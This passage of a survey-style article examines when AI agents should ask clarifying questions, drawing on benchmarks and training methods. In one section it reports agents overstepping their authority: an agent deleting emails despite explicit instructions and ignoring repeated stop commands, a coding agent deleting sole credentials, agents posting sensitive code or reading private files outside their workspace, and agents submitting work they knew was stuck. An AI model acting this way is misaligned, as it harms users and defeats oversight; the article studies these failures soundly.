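Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following". It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but describes rules as most useful in cases such as when mistakes would be so severe that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, a fixed rule is better suited to deleting an inbox than to choosing a report's format. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions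 when a task is ambiguous.

Neither company gives its models a formula for when to ask. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, how much a mistake would matter, and how much a question would bother the user.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Users let Claude Code act first more often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to stop checking every step and instead watch for something to go wrong. But people who had bad experiences may have given up before their 750th session, so the figures don't show that this way of working suits everyone.

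The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 5% of interruptions were made to change the requirements partway through, which a question at the start might not have prevented.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic counted only interruptions while the agent was working. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back far more often than it asked, but much of that pushback came after it had finished, so the two findings need not conflict. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The timing of questions matters especially in long tasks, where an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows.

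### Helping without working out the goal

An agent could also help people without asking about their goal or guessing it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton, proposes an assistant that tries to increase the human's empowerment, or how strongly the human's actions affect what happens later. For example, the assistant can move a box that blocks a corridor without knowing which room the human wants to reach.

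The paper measures this influence by mutual information, written I. This is the same quantity as expected information gain, but applied to actions and their results instead of answers and intents. It measures how much easier a future state, s⁺, is to predict for someone who knows what the human does now. The assistant tries to maximise the discounted total over time:

E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ^H; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Suppose the agent has prepared two versions of the email, one for each group, and the principal can send either with one click. If the principal is equally likely to choose each, the click determines who receives the report, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent has already sent the report to the department, the click changes nothing and the mutual information is 0. An agent with this objective therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, even if nobody tells it which outcomes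 are bad.

Earlier methods estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how much the results varied, which is hard to scale up. The 2024 method instead trains a neural network to estimate the influence of the human's actual behaviour. It outperformed the earlier methods in a grid world with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a video game where players cook together.

The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, empowerment sets a minimum for people's average reward. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real principals are far more predictable. Hardly anyone wants their report sent to a random stranger, so an agent that kept that option open would waste effort.

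Empowerment also doesn't distinguish between choices that matter to the principal and choices that don't. A choice of ten fonts could count for more than a choice between two groups of recipients. Sending a report removes the option of holding it back, so it lowers empowerment even when the principal asked for it to be sent. Empowerment is more useful for preparing for a decision than for making one.

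### When agents act wrongly

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation, in which she told the agent three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, to stop while it continued to run commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

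Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier material to make room for more. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later wrote to her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because a model can produce such an apology whatever caused the mistake.

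Yue had made her intent clear, so this wasn't an ordinary misreading of an ambiguous request, and a clarifying question at the start would have added nothing. A permission check outside the model could have helped, because compaction can't delete it. The incident also shows that acting first requires an agent that people can interrupt, since Yue's corrections were clear and came within minutes but had no effect.

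Coding agents have made more direct mistakes about what a request covers. SmarterArticles describes an example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper by Yubin Qu and colleagues, in which Claude Code carries out a cleanup job by deleting every file it finds. The deleted files include the only copy of the credentials for a live system, which a later correction can't restore.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority. The researchers collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks, each with a list of actions that the principal hadn't authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but not post there. An agent that posts the principal's sensitive code and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but exceeded its authority. The researchers ran every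 task with four models, two levels of reasoning and three kinds of supporting software.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The researchers built every task around a situation known to cause trouble, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday tasks. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

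The researchers tested whether agents hold back more when overstepping would do harm, using 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action directly harmed safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Harm isn't the same as irreversibility, but the result gives little reason to trust agents to recognise by themselves when acting first is dangerous.

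Agents can also go too far in looking things up. When a user asked for the quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Asking the user might have bothered them less than that search.

Zhang and colleagues argue that overstepping damages the relationship even when nothing is lost. In their example, an agent is supposed to suggest which emails to delete, but deletes some itself. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, but the user now has to wonder what else the agent might do. If a mistake makes the principal start checking everything the agent does, the principal spends time on that checking as well as on writing the correction, so acting first is less attractive than the earlier calculation suggests.

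Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, supporting software, reasoning effort and subject of the task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the mistakes, because the agents chose when to ask, and runs in which they were cautious enough to do so may have gone better anyway. The simulated principal also refused every unauthorised action agents proposed, whereas a busy person might approve one without reading it closely. Agents consulted the principal in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

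## Do language agents ask about what matters?

Every argument for asking depends on the agent being able to tell which gaps in a request matter. Systems such as REVOIR calculate what an answer would be worth, but most agents leave this to the language model's judgement. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that this judgement is often poor, even in models that do the task well when given all the information.

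An agent can fail to notice that information is missing, ask about a detail that makes no difference, or get a useful answer and not act on it. With the report, it could send the email without considering which team the principal meant, ask about the file format instead of the recipients, or be told "just the core team" and still use the address list it had prepared for the department.

### Planning with hidden facts

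To find out whether agents ask about the right things, researchers need to know how much each missing fact matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, scheduling jobs and assigning nurses. The test is called Ask2Decide.

In one task, an operator asks the agent to plan the morning's rides for two vehicles with the shortest total distance. The agent has records of addresses, distances and working hours. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The agent can ask questions and run an optimisation solver, a program that finds the best plan for given conditions. It knows that its first plan counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

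The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" learns the deadline, but one that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. This rule stops the agent from getting every fact with one general question. It also makes the test harder than ordinary work, where a dispatcher would probably mention the deadline in reply to either question.

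A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the proportion by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The researchers then define the regret of not knowing a fact:

regret = minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

Suppose the best route is 100 km without the 10:00 deadline and 135 km with it. The 100 km route fails completely if the deadline holds. The 135 km route is at worst 35% too long, when there is no deadline, so it is the safest choice and the regret is 0.35. If the same plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and asking can't improve the decision. Unlike the value of information, regret uses the worse case, so calculating it doesn't require estimating how likely each fact is.

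A fact can have a large effect on the result even if not knowing it causes no regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. Other facts matter only in combination. A 25-minute limit on each ride changes nothing by itself, but not knowing it causes a regret of 0.14 once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

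The researchers also added look-alikes, which resemble the important facts but don't change the best plan. For instance, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which the best plan allows for anyway. The 43 tasks contain 131 facts that change the plan and 95 look-alikes. Four models did the planning, with a simulated operator based on how real people had answered:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Final plan impossible | Important facts learned | Look-alikes learned |
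|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every hidden fact from the start, their first plans were impossible on only 5% to 28% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information, although some models struggled with the largest tasks even with all the facts.

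The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes, so their questions favored the important facts only slightly. On 17 of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

Some questions about look-alikes are reasonable. Before asking, an agent can't know that vehicle 2's deadline is a harmless 10:40 and not, say, 9:00, so even an excellent planner would learn some facts that turned out not to matter. But this doesn't explain why the models missed about half or more of the important facts. They had a solver and could have used it to test which vehicle's deadline would disrupt the plan most. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way but haven't tested it.

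The results after revision partly support acting first. On the easy and medium tasks, the three models that asked regularly reached a loss of 0.13 or less after at most two rejections. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, produced far fewer impossible plans in the end. Acting first works only when someone checks the plan before carrying it out. Revision also makes the quality of an agent's final result a poor measure of how well it asks.

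### Not noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents notice gaps at all. They took 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-4o turn each one into a vague summary. An agent then received either the full report or the summary, along with an instruction that it could ask questions. In a second version, the instruction strongly encouraged questions. The table gives the share of vague requests on which the agent failed to ask, and the share of complete requests on which it asked unnecessarily:

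| Model | Failed to ask, neutral instruction | Asked needlessly, neutral instruction | Failed to ask, strong encouragement | Asked needlessly, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

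When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about almost everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The gaps should have been easy to notice, because the summaries were vaguer than most real reports, which usually include code or error messages. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also miss gaps.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested later models on 300 software and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps that prevent the agent from finishing correctly. For example, a database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and some software requirements contradict each other. If the agent asks about a gap, a simulated colleague supplies the missing information. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at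 least one of three attempts, and how well it asked:

| Model and type of task | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
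| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 41% of the time. The share of gaps found is more informative, and on software tasks no model found more than 36.2%.

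Many of these gaps appear only once the work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database requests when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could only read the request and ask questions. An interview before the work started would have missed most of them. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps of this kind on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common they are, but they are a problem for any agent that asks all its questions first.

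Some agents notice a problem and still don't ask. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into types. In 45% of the failures that the model classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted confidently on a false belief.

Changing an agent's instructions can help, but the same instructions don't work for every agent. In *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up with commercial coding agents, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told the agents that they would fail if they didn't ask. Together with stricter rules about when to ask, this raised the share of tasks that OpenAI's Codex solved from 7% to 53%. The best instructions for Claude Code raised its share only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against treating patterns in existing code as answers. In everyday work,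 such a rule would make an agent ask about many things that the code does settle.

Another approach, tested in *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), is to have one agent look for missing information while another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of incomplete requests, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to the blog article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full request. The pair therefore did almost as well as the model did with the full request. The model could apparently recognise missing information, but often overlooked it when it also had to write the code.

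The pair also chose well when not to ask. The article reports that the pair asked no questions on 31.2% of tasks and solved about 77% of those. An agent that couldn't ask questions solved about the same share of these tasks, far above its overall rate, so most of them needed no question.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) found that, in abstract planning problems, no model asked about a person's hidden goals unless the prompt called for questions. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the other prompts told the models to name the goals straight away.

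### Asking about the wrong thing

Noticing a gap doesn't guarantee a useful question. In the HiL-Bench results, only about a quarter of Claude's questions about software addressed a real gap, as did just over a third of Gemini's questions about databases. Trinh and colleagues combine this share, the precision, with the share of gaps found, the recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

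An agent that asked 50 questions, four of them relevant, and found four of five gaps would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 would be only 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. One weakness of the measure is that it counts a sensible question as irrelevant if it asks about a gap the researchers didn't think to list.

In the transcripts from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Llama asked questions that were too broad, such as whether there were any workarounds. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that the user couldn't be expected to know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program was supposed to behave. Looking things up can therefore improve an agent's questions as well as reduce their number.

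Models also differ in how readily they ask. Pu and colleagues tested them on LHAW, a set of 285 incomplete versions of long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and learned the least from each one, while Gemini models asked too few.

An agent's questions should also depend on how much damage a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests this with 69 groups of tasks that vary the clarity of the instruction and the possible damage but keep the correct action the same. Signs that a mistake could do more damage had only a weak effect on what the agents did. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people aren't very sensitive to this either, but an agent with access to a live system can do damage faster than a person can.

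### Searching for an answer that only the user has

When an agent can find the answer by searching, looking it up is a good alternative to asking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where searching isn't enough. Its test, DiscoBench, has 211 mainly Chinese questions that take several web searches to answer. Each has one to three points where the question could mean several people, versions or criteria, or where it contains a factual error. A simulated user gives the agent a clue that identifies the right path, but only if the agent asks.

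The best of 11 models answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers compared how often agents got past an ambiguous step, depending on what they did there:

| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Agents did slightly worse when they searched repeatedly before guessing than when they guessed early. Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates. It has evidence of the ambiguity but looks for more web pages, even though only the user can say which candidate they meant. But the agents chose their own approach, so harder steps may have led to both more searching and more wrong guesses. Asking the user had a much larger advantage, which is easier to explain because the user's clue settles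 the ambiguity.

Agents noticed factual errors in a question more easily than they noticed that several candidates fitted it. An error conflicts with what the search finds, while each candidate looks like a valid answer by itself. With the report, too, an agent would probably notice if the principal named a team that didn't exist, but might not look for a second team after finding one that fitted.

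The results also show that noticing gaps and asking good questions are separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them were good, and it usually made progress afterwards. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more often, but only 78.6% of its questions were good. Most models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so more time to think didn't solve the problem.

### Getting an answer and not using it

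When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about vague requests, every model solved more of them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when the requests were complete, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The agents fell short partly because they didn't ask some questions, and some also made poor use of the answers.

The clearest example is Qwen 3 Coder. The simulated user knew which files needed changes and would say so if asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems when it had this information and 38% when it didn't. Qwen solved 52% with it and 55% without. The models chose when to ask for file locations, so the problems in each group may have differed in difficulty. The problem is clearer in the transcripts, where Qwen received the locations, then searched the code again and found the same files itself, as if following a fixed routine.

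The ability to use answers depends on more than skill at the task. Claude Haiku 3.5 is a weaker programmer than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but both recovered up to about 80% of the success they had with full reports.

DiscoBench shows a similar gap between asking and succeeding. When Tao and colleagues warned the models that questions might be ambiguous, the models' average score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more individual steps after the warning but gave slightly fewer correct final answers. One unresolved step is enough to make a long search fail, so asking a better question at one step may not change the result.

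### When in a task an answer still helps

An agent can also ask a good question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table before it learns that "quarterly" meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they ran 84 LHAW tasks that lacked some information and inserted a message supplying it at a fixed point. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of the answer separately from the ability to ask.

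The researchers expected that an answer would lose value as the agent did more work that depended on it:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If knowing the goal at the start raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, and three quarters of the actions so far depended on the goal, learning it now can add at most 10 points. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

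The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the code-repair tasks take up to 121:

| Missing information | In the request | After 10% of the task | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
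| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Here, the input is the data the agent should use, such as a particular folder. In tool use, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it in the request, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. In one of these tasks, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned the right format halfway through had to discard several actions, and those that didn't learn it until 90% had already finished in the wrong format.

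In code repair, learning the goal was still valuable near the end of a task, probably because an agent can rewrite its code. Gulati and colleagues warn that an answer in the second half of a task can be worse than none. The table supports this mainly for answers about inputs in tool use, where an answer 90% of the way through lowered success from 33% to 25%. In code repair, every late answer helped. Each row combines only 18 to 31 task-model pairs, so small differences could be noise.

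In a separate experiment on office tasks, the agents could ask questions themselves, and the instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals, but the evidence is indirect. The finding that agents need to learn the goal early comes from the tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, learning the goal made no clear difference at any point, because the agents rarely succeeded even with full information.

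An agent system that searches for gaps separately from the main work may also notice them sooner. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that Edwards and Schuster's single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, while their two-agent system asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

Together with HiL-Bench, these results suggest that an agent should settle the goal before it does much work, because everything else depends on it. It can ask about other details later, once it has looked for them and knows which ones it can't find. For the report, it should find out early whether the principal wants an analysis or a one-page summary, but it can wait until the report is ready to send before asking who should receive it.

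### How far to trust simulated users

Most of these results come from tests with simulated users, but for Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks. The participants weren't experts, so they received the hidden facts as notes, could check each plan against the true conditions, and could get hints about which fact a question concerned. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did the planning.

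The researchers compared the participants with a default simulator, a language model given the same facts and a prompt with the rules for answering. People wrote shorter replies, and when they replied to a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the simulator. A person might write "no, that won't work", while the simulator would usually add that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. Acting first and waiting for corrections therefore looks easier with a default simulator than it is with people. Tang and colleagues cite several other comparisons in which simulated users were more cooperative than real ones and made agents look more successful.

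The researchers used the sessions to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp. At each turn, a program chooses how to react, based on how often people rejected a plan, hinted or gave the correction. A language model then selects the facts to mention and writes a reply of a typical length. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan. Across 11 measures, its average difference from people was about half that of the default simulator. This result may overstate how closely CalOp matches people, because the comparison included replies from people whose behaviour the researchers had used to build it.

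The main conclusion of Ask2Decide holds with people as well as with simulators:

| Who answered | First plan impossible when the agent had to ask | First plan impossible with all facts | Final plan impossible when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Default simulator | 48.5% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

In a separate run on 24 tasks, the same model's first plan was impossible 14 times with the default simulator and 16 times with CalOp. When the model had all the facts, its first plan was impossible only once or twice. Missing information was therefore the main cause of impossible first plans, whether the default simulator or CalOp answered the model's questions.

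The size of the effect is less certain. First plans failed less often with people than with the default simulator, but slightly more often with CalOp than with the default, so replies that look more human don't necessarily give more realistic results. The rates of 58% to 98% for the four models come from CalOp and include harder tasks, so they may be too high for real operators. The weak preference for important facts also comes only from CalOp. It remains when facts the operator volunteered are left out, so it probably isn't just a product of how CalOp answers.

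In the other studies too, an unrealistic simulated user can't explain why an agent never asks, because the user replies only after a question. But the success rates after asking are probably too high in Ambig-SWE, where the simulated user had the full report and a list of the files to change, and in DiscoBench, where it had a clue for each ambiguity. Real users may not know the answer or may give only part of it. HiL-Bench could understate success after asking, because its simulated colleague replies only "irrelevant question" when a question misses the listed gaps, while a real colleague might guess what the agent needed and tell it.

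## Training models to ask

Changing an agent's instructions made some models in these tests ask better questions and barely affected others. Developers can also train models to ask, but this requires a reward that is higher for good questions, and the ratings used to train most chatbots don't provide one.

### Why rating single replies discourages questions

A clarifying question looks unhelpful until the user answers it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One possible reply is finished code that also removes punctuation and common words, though the user didn't ask for that. The other asks which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors.

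A language model that rated the two replies for helpfulness preferred the one with code to the one that asked a question. An automatic check gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When both conversations continued with a simulated user, the one that began with a question ended in code that passed every test, while the other's code was still wrong.

When RLHF annotators compare a clarifying question with code based on a guess about the user's intent, they normally do so at the point where the code looks better. An annotator whose own intent matches the guess also gains nothing from the question. If most annotators share that intent, a majority vote hides the people for whom the guess was wrong.

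### Rewarding a question for the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) propose in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that annotators judge a clarifying question only after answering it and seeing the model's next reply. If 60% of people who ask how long a football match lasts mean soccer and the rest mean American football, the answer "90 minutes" satisfies 60% of them, while asking which sport they mean can satisfy everyone. If they all meant soccer, both replies would satisfy everyone, and the method breaks such ties in favour of answering directly.

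The researchers simulated the annotators, using questions that several people had already answered differently. They first used examples to teach Llama 3 to ask questions, after which it had an F1 score of 31.5 for matching the answers people expected. Further training on ratings of single replies lowered the score to 30.9, while training on the finished exchanges raised it to 36.5. Two other small models also did better with the second method, by about 4.5 points.

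Resolving ambiguity may not explain the whole gain, because Llama 3 improved just as much on questions with only one meaning. The simulated user knew the expected answer and may have hinted at it, although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright.

Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Asking at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time.

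Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, apply the same idea to open-ended requests such as advice on job interviews. Each round of training has four steps:

1. GPT-4 sees a task and an invented person's profile, and writes a personalised answer.
2. The model in training sees only the task. It holds ten conversations with a simulated user who has the profile, each with up to three questions.
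3. The researchers keep the conversation after which the original model would have been most likely to write GPT-4's answer.
4. They train the original model on the questions in that conversation and on an answer that the current model writes after it.

The score in the third step is:

score = log P(GPT-4's answer | task, conversation)

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Most of this improvement seems to come from the trained model making better use of the replies to its questions. When the original model wrote answers based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%.

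The fourth step is meant to prevent two failures. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. A model trained on GPT-4's answers made up facts about the user, because those answers used details that had never appeared in the conversation.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Both 2024 methods judge a question by one final answer. CollabLLM also counts the user's effort along the way. For each candidate reply, it simulates how the conversation might continue and calculates:

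reward = average of [task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score]

The length includes everything the user has to read and write, and λ is its weight. The judge, a language model, rates how engaging the conversation is. A model might earn rewards based on approval by manipulating the user. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between results and computing time.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on writing, programming and mathematics. The share of programming problems it solved rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for a prompt that encouraged questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those using the original. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

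On a different set of questions, which it hadn't trained on, the model asked too often:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

Training made the model detect far more of the ambiguous requests, but it also nearly tripled the number of unnecessary clarifying questions. If one request in ten were ambiguous, more than four in five of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

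Later methods penalize asking. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) subtracts a set penalty from the reward for each question, which builds the value-of-information rule into training.

Models that weren't trained to ask can also ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests general-purpose models and penalizes long conversations. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, often identified the user's intent but asked so much that its total reward was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, came close to the best possible reward.

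### Rewarding information about the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for making the user's true goal easier to predict:

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] ÷ L

G is a written description of the goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the reply. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the part in brackets, averaged over all possible goals and replies, would equal the expected information gain. A model that asks nothing scores exactly 0.

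In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. If the agent asks whether they still want the grey pair, the reply adds no information and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how they want to pay, the customer gives the gift card number and the reward is 0.65, which means the reply made each token of the goal about 1.9 times as likely, on average.

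Like expected information gain, this reward does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A card number is long and impossible to guess, so learning it earns a large reward. Learning a single word such as "confidential" might earn little, even if missing it would do more harm.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. Their data came from τ-Bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests from simulated users. At each of 2,676 points in these conversations, the small model proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers each one. The training algorithm compares every reward with the others in the group:

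advantage = (R − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

It then makes questions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The training tasks all involved retail, but the researchers also tested the model on airline bookings. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Who asks the questions | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
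| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Small model, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Small model, trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Small model, trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the user explains everything at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, since three percentage points on 50 airline tasks is only one or two tasks. They could hardly have been larger because, as the last row shows, this agent failed at least 80% of tasks even with full information, so missing information was rarely its main problem. Repeating the test with five different agents gave stronger evidence. All five did better on average with the trained model, and their combined success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task.

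The judge's ratings in the third row gave worse results than information gain, perhaps because a question can sound good without being useful. *SpeakRL* (2025) also used a language model to judge questions, but training this way improved task success and shortened conversations. The outcome may depend on the judge's criteria.

Deng and colleagues can calculate their reward only when they know the user's goal. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, avoid this by measuring how much a reply changes what the agent does next:

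r = [log P(next action | history, reply) − log P(next action | history, no reply)] ÷ length of the action

Suppose a user asks for a flight next week, and the agent asks which day. The user replies "Friday", and the agent searches for Friday flights. Because the reply made this search much more likely, the method rewards the question even if the booking later fails. But a misleading reply can change the agent's action just as much as a useful one, so the method also rewards completing the task. It gives the reward for information more weight when all attempts at a task have similar outcomes, because those outcomes provide little evidence of which questions helped.

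Kong and colleagues report improvements of 14% to 16% over GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

### Questions before a long research task

A deep research agent can spend half an hour on a report that answers the wrong question. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to interview the user first. Another model turns the interview into a detailed request for the research agent.

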